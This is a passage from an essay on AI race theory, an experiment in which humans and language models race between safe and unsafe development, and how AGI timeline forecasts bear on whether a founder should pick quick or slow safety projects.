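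Armstrong and colleagues conclude instead that openness can make the race more dangerous. For two bitter rivals with *µ* = 2, their formulas give no risk of disaster if neither knows any capabilities, 33 per cent if each knows its own, and 42 per cent if both know both. A leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its safety to stay ahead. Emery and colleagues think this result depends on the assumption that even the smallest lead guarantees a win. If luck also matters, firms that find they are far apart compete less, and public knowledge of capabilities is often safer than private knowledge. Gan considers laboratories that publish every discovery immediately. None of them could get ahead, so they would slow to the coordinated pace. In practice, laboratories publish late and withhold some research, and foreign rivals can read what they do publish.

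### How people behaved in an experimental race

All these models assume that developers calculate their interests correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) instead reports how 338 participants behaved in two-person races. Players repeatedly chose between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round.

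A player's risk of a setback rose in proportion to how often they chose Unsafe. A player who chose Unsafe in every round faced the maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. In a 90 per cent group, someone who chose Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 45 per cent risk.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), which later reproduced the game with language models, gives the rest of its rules. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared them. Choosing Unsafe also earned more points in every round, for example 2.4 instead of 1 against a rival who chose Safe. Only a player who won or tied could suffer the setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned.

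Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses before the experiment, and the data supported neither. They expected participants to behave more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but found no significant difference. They also expected participants' general attitude to risk, which they measured separately, to predict their choices, but it did not.

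They then looked for other patterns. These exploratory findings are weaker evidence, because researchers who try many comparisons will sometimes find a pattern by chance. The most consistent pattern was that players copied their rivals. In the fullest analysis, a rival's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds that a player would choose Unsafe next by about 1.8. A player who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would choose it about 65 per cent of the time.

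The evidence on falling behind is less solid than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one further behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe. This relation was barely significant when the analysis accounted for players' first choices (*p* = 0.048, against the usual threshold of 0.05) and not significant when it didn't (*p* = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates point slightly the other way, with a lead associated with more Unsafe choices.

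Fernández Domingos and Han describe the pattern as a fear of falling behind, but the rules of the game could produce it without fear. Suppose a player has chosen Safe for five rounds, while her rival chose Unsafe four times and Safe once. She has moved 5 steps and he has moved 7. If he plays Safe from now on, she stays two steps behind and never wins by playing Safe too, but if she plays Unsafe, she gains half a step a round and draws level after four rounds.

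Once a sixth round has begun, there is a 51 per cent chance that the race will last through the ninth, when the trailing player would catch up. She risks nothing until then, because a player who finishes behind cannot suffer a setback, and she earns 2.4 points a round instead of 1. If the race ends when they are level after nine rounds, she has 63 points, 13 from the rounds and 50 from half the prize. She has chosen Unsafe in four of the nine rounds, so with a maximum risk of 90 per cent she has a 40 per cent chance of losing everything. Her expected total is about 38 points, compared with 7.4 if she had stayed Safe, so anyone playing for points would take the gamble.

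A company that is behind may also feel it has little to lose. If it is careless, it can harm people outside the company. In the experiment, a player's setback harmed nobody else, so the experiment leaves out the shared catastrophe that matters most in the formal models. Every participant also had exactly one rival, so the experiment cannot show how adding a competitor affects the race.

### Races between language models

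Pham and colleagues varied the number of competitors from two to five, but used language models as the players. They tested seven models and found no general effect of adding companies. The share of Unsafe choices did not rise or fall steadily as the group grew, and the pattern differed from model to model. Giving a model a different personality to play could also change how it responded to being behind.

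Some models could recite the rules but made mistakes about who was ahead or the payoff of a choice. Describing the same game differently, or doing the arithmetic for the model, could change its later choices. An Unsafe choice may therefore result from such a mistake rather than a strategy. Pham and colleagues treat their findings as exploratory and limit them to the models and instructions they tested.

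The larger games also had different payoffs from the two-player game. Under the group payoff rules, two companies that both choose Safe earn 1 point each per round, while five that all choose Safe lose 0.2 points each. If all choose Unsafe, each earns 2 points in a pair and 0.8 in a group of five. Even a clear increase in Unsafe choices could therefore have come from the lower payoffs rather than the added rivals. A better test would keep the payoffs for each choice as similar as possible across group sizes, use human players, and make a disaster harm everyone.

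### What carries over to small organisations

A company that starts training frontier models counts as an additional competitor in these theories of the race. On balance, the theory suggests that it makes the race more dangerous, unless it is more cautious than the others and can stay that way. How much harm it does depends on when it enters. In the first example from Armstrong and colleagues, adding a second team raises the chance of disaster by 50 percentage points, and adding a fourth raises it by only 8. If DeepMind was the only serious contender in 2015, founding OpenAI may have added far more danger than founding another such company would now.

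Most small organisations are not competitors, so a result about the number of firms does not apply to them directly. They become relevant only if they change what a competitor can do. The effects below are inferences from the models, which their creators did not test on suppliers or schools.

A supplier that improves AI teams' capabilities can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on which team it sells to. Armstrong and colleagues find that when every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by *e*, the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. If the rivals are bitter (*e* = 1) and the leader is ahead by 0.6, its safety level is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40 per cent. Selling the second team a capability improvement of 0.2 cuts the lead to 0.4 and raises the chance to 60 per cent. Selling the same improvement to the leader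 instead would lower the chance to 20 per cent, and selling it to both would leave it at 40 per cent.

Mechanize's deal with Google seems to help a team that was behind, at least in coding. But this calculation leaves out when AGI arrives, and the harm from making it arrive sooner could easily outweigh the benefit of a longer lead.

A testing firm can change the race by reducing how much safety slows developers down. Suppose three bitter rivals don't know their capabilities, *µ* is 1, and a new method lets them reach any given level of safety while giving up only two-thirds as much speed as usual. That has the same effect as raising *µ* to 1.5. The rivals choose more safety because it slows them less, and the chance of disaster falls from 67 to 50 per cent.

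Safety research can also make each month of waiting more useful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two countries racing to deploy AGI. The chance that the AGI is safe grows with the time they spend on research, at a speed set by the "safety learning rate". A testing firm that finds faults sooner would raise that rate. However, Gan's work suggests a limit to what safety suppliers can do while the race continues. Making every laboratory use 25 per cent of its computing power for safety, five times his usual assumption, lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to 54 per cent.

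A school has no such direct effect, though its graduates may add to a frontier developer's speed or safety. If they become inspectors who can tell whether a company has secretly sped up, they make it easier for rivals to avoid rushing. A course that teaches nurses to question an AI system's advice may be well worth running, but these models don't help decide whether to run it.

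## How much time the racing argument assumes

People who tell founders to hurry usually cite how soon they expect AGI. But their advice also depends on how long the winner's lead would stay decisive and how long the founder's own project would take to produce results.

Suppose a founder is certain that AGI will arrive at the start of 2030. In January 2027 she begins a four-year programme to train safety inspectors, who will start work a year after AGI arrives. If the winner of the race is by then too powerful for anyone to inspect, the programme will have been a waste. If rivals caught up within months and governments are still writing the rules, the inspectors will have plenty of work. If she instead retrained experienced engineers in one year, they would start work two years before AGI arrives, and the length of the winner's lead would matter much less to her. The same arrival date is therefore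 a reason to drop the programme only if the training is slow and the lead is decisive.

### How long a lead might last

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project used Epoch AI's capabilities index to estimate that China's best models were about seven months behind the leaders. The leading score was rising by about 15 points a year, so a seven-month lag equalled about 9 points. If the leader used its own AI to double its pace and the follower did not, the gap would grow to about 24 points within a year. At its existing pace, the follower would then need another nineteen months to reach the level the leader had at the end of that year.

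Theft could close the gap much faster. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that if an American company soon trains an AI that outperforms human AI researchers, China will probably be able to steal the recipe and perhaps the model itself.

Whether a nineteen-month lead would be decisive depends on what the leader could do in that time. It might win most of the market for coding agents, though customers could switch back once a rival caught up. Whether it could disarm a nuclear-armed country is much less clear. The best-known forecasts estimate when AI will reach some level of capability. A founder who bases her deadline on them is assuming that a lead becomes permanent at about the same time.

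### A simple model of payoff delay

The simplest model assumes that AGI has the same chance of arriving each month until it arrives. Let *M* be the founder's median, the number of years within which she thinks AGI has an even chance of arriving. The chance that it hasn't arrived is a half after *M* years, a quarter after 2*M* and an eighth after 3*M*. A project with a payoff delay of *L* years therefore takes effect before AGI with probability 2^(−*L*/*M*).

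AGI has about a 21 per cent chance of arriving in any one year if *M* is 3, and about a 3 per cent chance if *M* is 24. The table compares a project that takes one year to have an effect with one that takes four.

| Founder's belief | One-year project in time | Four-year project in time | How many times as valuable the four-year project must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| *M* = 3 | 79% | 40% | 2 |
| *M* = 24 | 97% | 89% | 1.09 |
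| Equal belief in both | 88% | 64% | 1.37 |

The last column shows the one-year project's chance divided by the four-year project's. For a single median *M*, this ratio equals 2^(3/*M*), so the delays affect it only through their three-year difference.

Suppose the one-year project is a tool for monitoring AI agents, and the founder thinks that training inspectors for four years would do 1.5 times as much good if both projects finished in time. She should build the tool if *M* is 3 and train the inspectors if *M* is 24. If she finds the two medians equally believable, she should train the inspectors, because the tool is only 1.37 times as likely to be finished in time. So she can take a three-year median seriously and still reasonably choose the slower project.

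People who try to slow the race are trying to increase *M* rather than reduce *L*. If they raised *M* from 3 years to 6, a four-year project's chance of finishing in time would rise from 40 to 63 per cent, and every other slow project's chance would rise too.

### What the simple model leaves out

The model treats a project as worthless if AGI arrives first, but some work would keep part of its value. Inspectors might still be half as useful after AGI, because somebody has to visit the data centres, while a tool built for today's agents might be useless. With *M* = 3, the inspectors have a 40 per cent chance of being in time. Adding half of the remaining 60 per cent gives them 70 per cent of their full value on average, so they would need to be only 1.14 times as valuable as the tool to be an equally good choice. The model also leaves out the benefit of being early, although a safety product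 that goes on sale six months sooner protects people during that time.

Other work may matter more if AGI is near, because fewer people will have had time to do it. Cotton-Barratt (2015) expresses this idea as a formula in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. He argues that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of total effort should add roughly the same chance of solving it. Going from 10 researchers to 20 helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so one extra researcher adds about a hundred times as much in the smaller group.

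Cotton-Barratt compares safety work aimed at AI that arrives within 20 years (*S*, for soon) with work aimed at AI that arrives 20 to 70 years from now (*L*, for later, and nothing to do with payoff delay). He multiplies three ratios:

*v*(*S*)/*v*(*L*) = *p*(*S*)/*p*(*L*) × *n*(*S*)/*n*(*L*) × *r*(*L*)/*r*(*S*)

In this formula, *v* is the value of a little extra work, *p* is the probability that AI arrives in that period, *n* is how relevant today's work would be, and *r* is the total work people will have done before they need a solution. His colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied estimates, and multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or about 3.3. They thought early AI was only about a fifth as likely as later AI, but by these estimates preparing for it was still about three times as valuable.

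There were few estimates, and they varied widely. Combining everyone's lowest figures gives 0.12, and combining the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt does not take the output at face value either, and mainly concludes that neither kind of work is so much better that people should ignore the other.

His other model assumes that work attracts more work, so someone who enlarges a field by 1 per cent today leaves it 1 per cent larger from then on. Extra work is then worth more the less people have done so far, however long AI takes to arrive. The same colleagues estimated that people had done three times as much work on the later problem as on the earlier one. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, which makes work on the later problem about one and a half times as valuable as work on the earlier one. A school whose graduates recruit and teach others is closer to this model, while a firm that sells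 monitors is closer to the first.

Since 2015, organisations such as 80,000 Hours have moved towards AGI, so the ratio of 10 for total work may now be nearer 2. But few people in the field would still say early AI is only a fifth as likely as later AI. Someone who thought the two periods equally likely would get 1 × 1.5 × 2 = 3, which is close to Cotton-Barratt's original estimate.

The founder's choice between the tool and the inspectors can change if she thinks her work would matter three times as much under the short median. If she thinks both medians are equally likely to be right, the inspectors then have to be 1.61 times as valuable as the tool to be the better choice. If they are only 1.5 times as valuable, she should now build the tool.

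Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, had a different emphasis a year before Cotton-Barratt. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, written for the Global Priorities Project, he argued that people see distant problems poorly. A researcher might spend ten years on one way of making AI safe and then learn that it was the wrong problem, or that other people would have solved it anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done at the time had less than a tenth of the value it would have later, and that an hour spent building a movement could produce a hundred hours of future work.

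He gave other reasons to start some things early. A movement heading in the wrong direction loses less if someone corrects it soon, and a person who learns a skill early can use it for longer. Some work also has to happen in sequence, so hiring twice as many people will not halve the time it takes. For example, before the founder can train inspectors, somebody has to work out what they should inspect and then teach the teachers.

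Readers of Ord's essay objected that a movement needs real research to attract researchers, and that people may leave before the later, more useful period begins. In 2014 Ord relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate for roughly human-level AI was 2040, and he recommended a decade of growth and direction-setting before more direct research. That decade ended in 2024, so even someone who kept his original forecast should now be shifting towards direct work.

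In this model, growth outweighs the risk of being too late only when the doubling time is shorter than *M*. If a network of safety teachers doubles in size every five years, it will be four times as large in ten. With *M* = 3, there is only a 10 per cent chance that AGI will not have arrived by then, so the network's expected size while it can still help is 0.4 times its current size. With *M* = 24, it is 3 times its current size.

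Funding growth can also stop. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* argues for spending more now. It cites funding growth of roughly 37 per cent a year from 2015 to 2021 and names the FTX Foundation among the crucial donors. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022.

Unlike a single founder, a whole field can do several things at once. In a 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord agreed that work for short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, but he still favoured a balanced portfolio because nobody can be confident about the date. Cotton-Barratt's assumption about doublings suggests a rough balance. If quick and slow projects are equally good when they finish in time, a field should divide its money in proportion to their chances of doing so. With equal belief in both medians, 58 per cent would go to one-year projects and 42 per cent to four-year ones.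 With *M* = 3 alone, four-year projects would still get a third of the money.

A founder should therefore look at what other people are already doing. On the same assumptions, and if both medians are thought equally likely, when 90 per cent of the money has gone to one-year projects, the next dollar does about 6.6 times as much good in a four-year project as in another one-year project. That advantage disappears if other donors notice the gap and fill it first.

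### What each forecast dates

The AI Futures Project wrote the *AI 2027* scenario and has since published regular forecasts. Its main milestone for most of 2026 was an "automated coder", meaning AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. According to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

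*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimates how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies and extends the trend. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that programmers worked at twice their unaided speed, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19 times the unaided speed, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that puts the automated coder in May 2028.

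The date is sensitive to the inputs, especially the doubling time. If the extra speed doubled every ten months, the automated coder would arrive in early 2030. If programmers in August were working at only 1.2 times their unaided speed, the top of a range METR had measured, it would arrive in about May 2029. The forecasters also tried two other methods, based on company revenue and the length of tasks AI can complete. All three gave similar dates, which gave Kokotajlo some confidence. But the same few people chose the inputs for every method, and the AI Futures Project admits that they may have unconsciously favoured the dates they already believed.

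Then METR published a report that changed many people's forecasts. Three months earlier it had sent a small team to find out whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team spent eleven weeks on internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. The main result, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast, which matches the figure Lifland and colleagues use.

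Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Lorica adds that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers.

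Five days after the report, Lifland and colleagues said they all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

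If the chance of arrival is constant over time and matches the forecasters' range for white-collar work, the median is between 9 and 22 months. A one-year project would then have a 40 to 69 per cent chance of finishing in time, and a four-year project only a 3 to 22 per cent chance. To have the same expected value, the four-year project would have to be between 3 and 16 times as valuable when finished in time. The fit is crude, since the forecasters expect progress to speed up during the year, but few plans to train inspectors would be that much more valuable.

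There is some reason to update less than Lifland and colleagues did. Before the report, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4 per cent chance to an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November. When a measurement is that surprising, either the model or the measurement may be wrong. Their preliminary search for what went wrong concentrated on the model. Suppose METR would report such a figure 60 per cent of the time if it were true and 10 per cent of the time if it were not. Someone who initially gave the acceleration a 4 per cent chance should then raise that to 20 per cent. These reporting rates are made up, and Lifland and colleagues had other evidence besides METR's.

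Other forecasters reacted similarly. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. She works at METR but did not take part in the report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at slightly below 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than that or if it fails when AGI takes longer.

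Two larger groups gave later dates before METR's report came out. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). By July, more than 1,800 people had answered each of two questions about general AI on Metaculus, a public forecasting website.

| Forecast | Event | Date or chance |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Kokotajlo), April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
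| AI Futures Project (Halstead), August 2026 | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
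| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI better than 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 |

Averaging 2027, 2032 and 2050 to get 2036 would be a mistake, because the dates don't all refer to the same milestone. An AI system could design better models for years before it was better than nine in ten family lawyers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel was forecasting something closer to the second milestone.

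The forecasts also make different assumptions. Lifland and colleagues assume no deliberate slowdown. The expert panel's median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the panel gave an 80 per cent chance. Together these answers imply roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050, which makes *M* about 33 years instead of 24. For a four-year project, this raises the chance of being in time only from 89 to 92 per cent.

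Averaging medians can mislead even when all the forecasts are for the same event. The average of 3 and 24 years is 13.5, which as a median gives a four-year project an 81 per cent chance. Averaging the chances themselves gives 64 per cent, because the short median lowers the project's chance much more than the long median raises it. A founder who respects two forecasters should therefore work out her project's chance under each and average the results.

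### Slow progress outside the benchmarks

AI may improve quickly on tests and still take years to change how most people work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could finish with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and that the gap between forecasts and real work is widening.

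His evidence comes mostly from OpenAI and Google because Anthropic has not published comparable data. METR's report covers only Anthropic, so both could be right if Anthropic has pulled ahead. They could also be measuring different things, since a model may get much better at problems with clear answers while its users still spend hours explaining what they want.

If the companies that build AI find real work slow to automate, a hospital or a county court will probably take longer. In 2025 Karpathy told Patel that he expected AGI to blend into the growth of about 2 per cent a year that economies have had for some 250 years. Revenue data, however, suggests faster adoption than that prediction implies. The AI Futures Project notes that Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, which would be unlikely if customers weren't using the product. The project expected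 growth to slow to between fivefold and sevenfold a year.

Slow adoption gives some founders time beyond the date of AGI. Suppose AI can schedule a hospital's surgeries by 2028, but the hospital signs a contract in 2029, tests the system in 2030 and relies on it in 2031. A company that trains nurses to catch the system's mistakes has until 2031. Slow adoption doesn't give more time to a group that wants to stop a developer from losing control of its own models, because that danger begins inside the company, possibly before any customer has seen the models.

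### Whether founders act on their stated timelines

In *AI #195*, Zvi Mowshowitz sums up one part of the debate about short timelines with the line "If you fully believed that, you would act differently." The challenge is fair, but a founder's actions are weaker evidence of her beliefs than one might expect. If her median estimate for AGI is two years, there is still a 25 per cent chance that it will not have arrived in four. A founder who says "two years" and starts a four-year project may be insincere, or she may think the project is at least 2.8 times as valuable as her best one-year alternative.

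The known cases are few and mostly ambiguous. Ege Erdil, one of Mechanize's founders, has given 2045 as his median date for the full automation of remote work. That is consistent with founding a company to automate work, because he and his colleagues argue that automation is inevitable and good, not that it is near. Karpathy put AGI about a decade away while he was teaching, and gave no new date when he left for Anthropic. 80,000 Hours kept its focus on AGI after it began to expect AGI later. That makes sense if the focus is right under either date, but then the date doesn't justify the focus. Its decision to restart its headhunting service was a clearer response to shorter timelines.

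Founders also have reasons to state short timelines in public. An investor who thinks the opportunity will close in two years is less likely to wait for next year's accounts before investing. A recruit may accept a lower salary if she believes these are the last years in which her work will matter. A founder can benefit from this without lying, by quoting the earliest of several forecasts she respects, or by giving a date for an automated coder to an audience that will take it as a date for AGI.

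Giving donors a shorter timeline than one believes can change which project they fund. For example, a founder with a one-year project might privately hold a median estimate of 8 years until AGI but tell donors 3. With a median of 8, a rival's four-year project has a 71 per cent chance of being in time and needs to be only 1.3 times as valuable as hers to be the better choice. With a median of 3, it has a 40 per cent chance and must be twice as valuable. If it is really 1.6 times as valuable, donors who rely on her stated figure will fund her project, although the rival's is the better choice by her private estimate.

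It is hard to separate motive from evidence in Anthropic's recent statements. Cotra reports that the company told prospective shareholders in November that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) points out that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors may like a company whose products improve twice as fast. On the other hand, METR reached its own conclusions, and Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, says the work began earlier in the year because the company expected progress to keep accelerating. Buyers can also sue a company if its share offering document misleads them.

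Campaigners also have an incentive to forecast short timelines. Lifland and colleagues use their forecast to argue for an industry-wide pause, and Kokotajlo sits on the board of Apollo, which sells protection against badly behaved AI agents. But the AI Futures Project publishes its methods and inputs, so it is easier to find errors in its forecasts than in a date that a founder mentions on a podcast. Its members have also moved their dates later when progress was slower than they expected, even though this made their warnings less urgent.

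Social pressure used to favour later dates for AGI. Cotton-Barratt suspected in 2015 that people avoided preparing for early AI because they would probably look silly if it came late. A professor who wants her colleagues' respect may still feel that pressure, while a founder in San Francisco may look odd if she expects AGI in 2045. An investor or recruit can reduce some of the effect of this pressure by asking the founder which event her date refers to, and which of her plans she would drop if the date moved by five years. If she would drop none of them, she has some other reason for her plans, which may be a better one.
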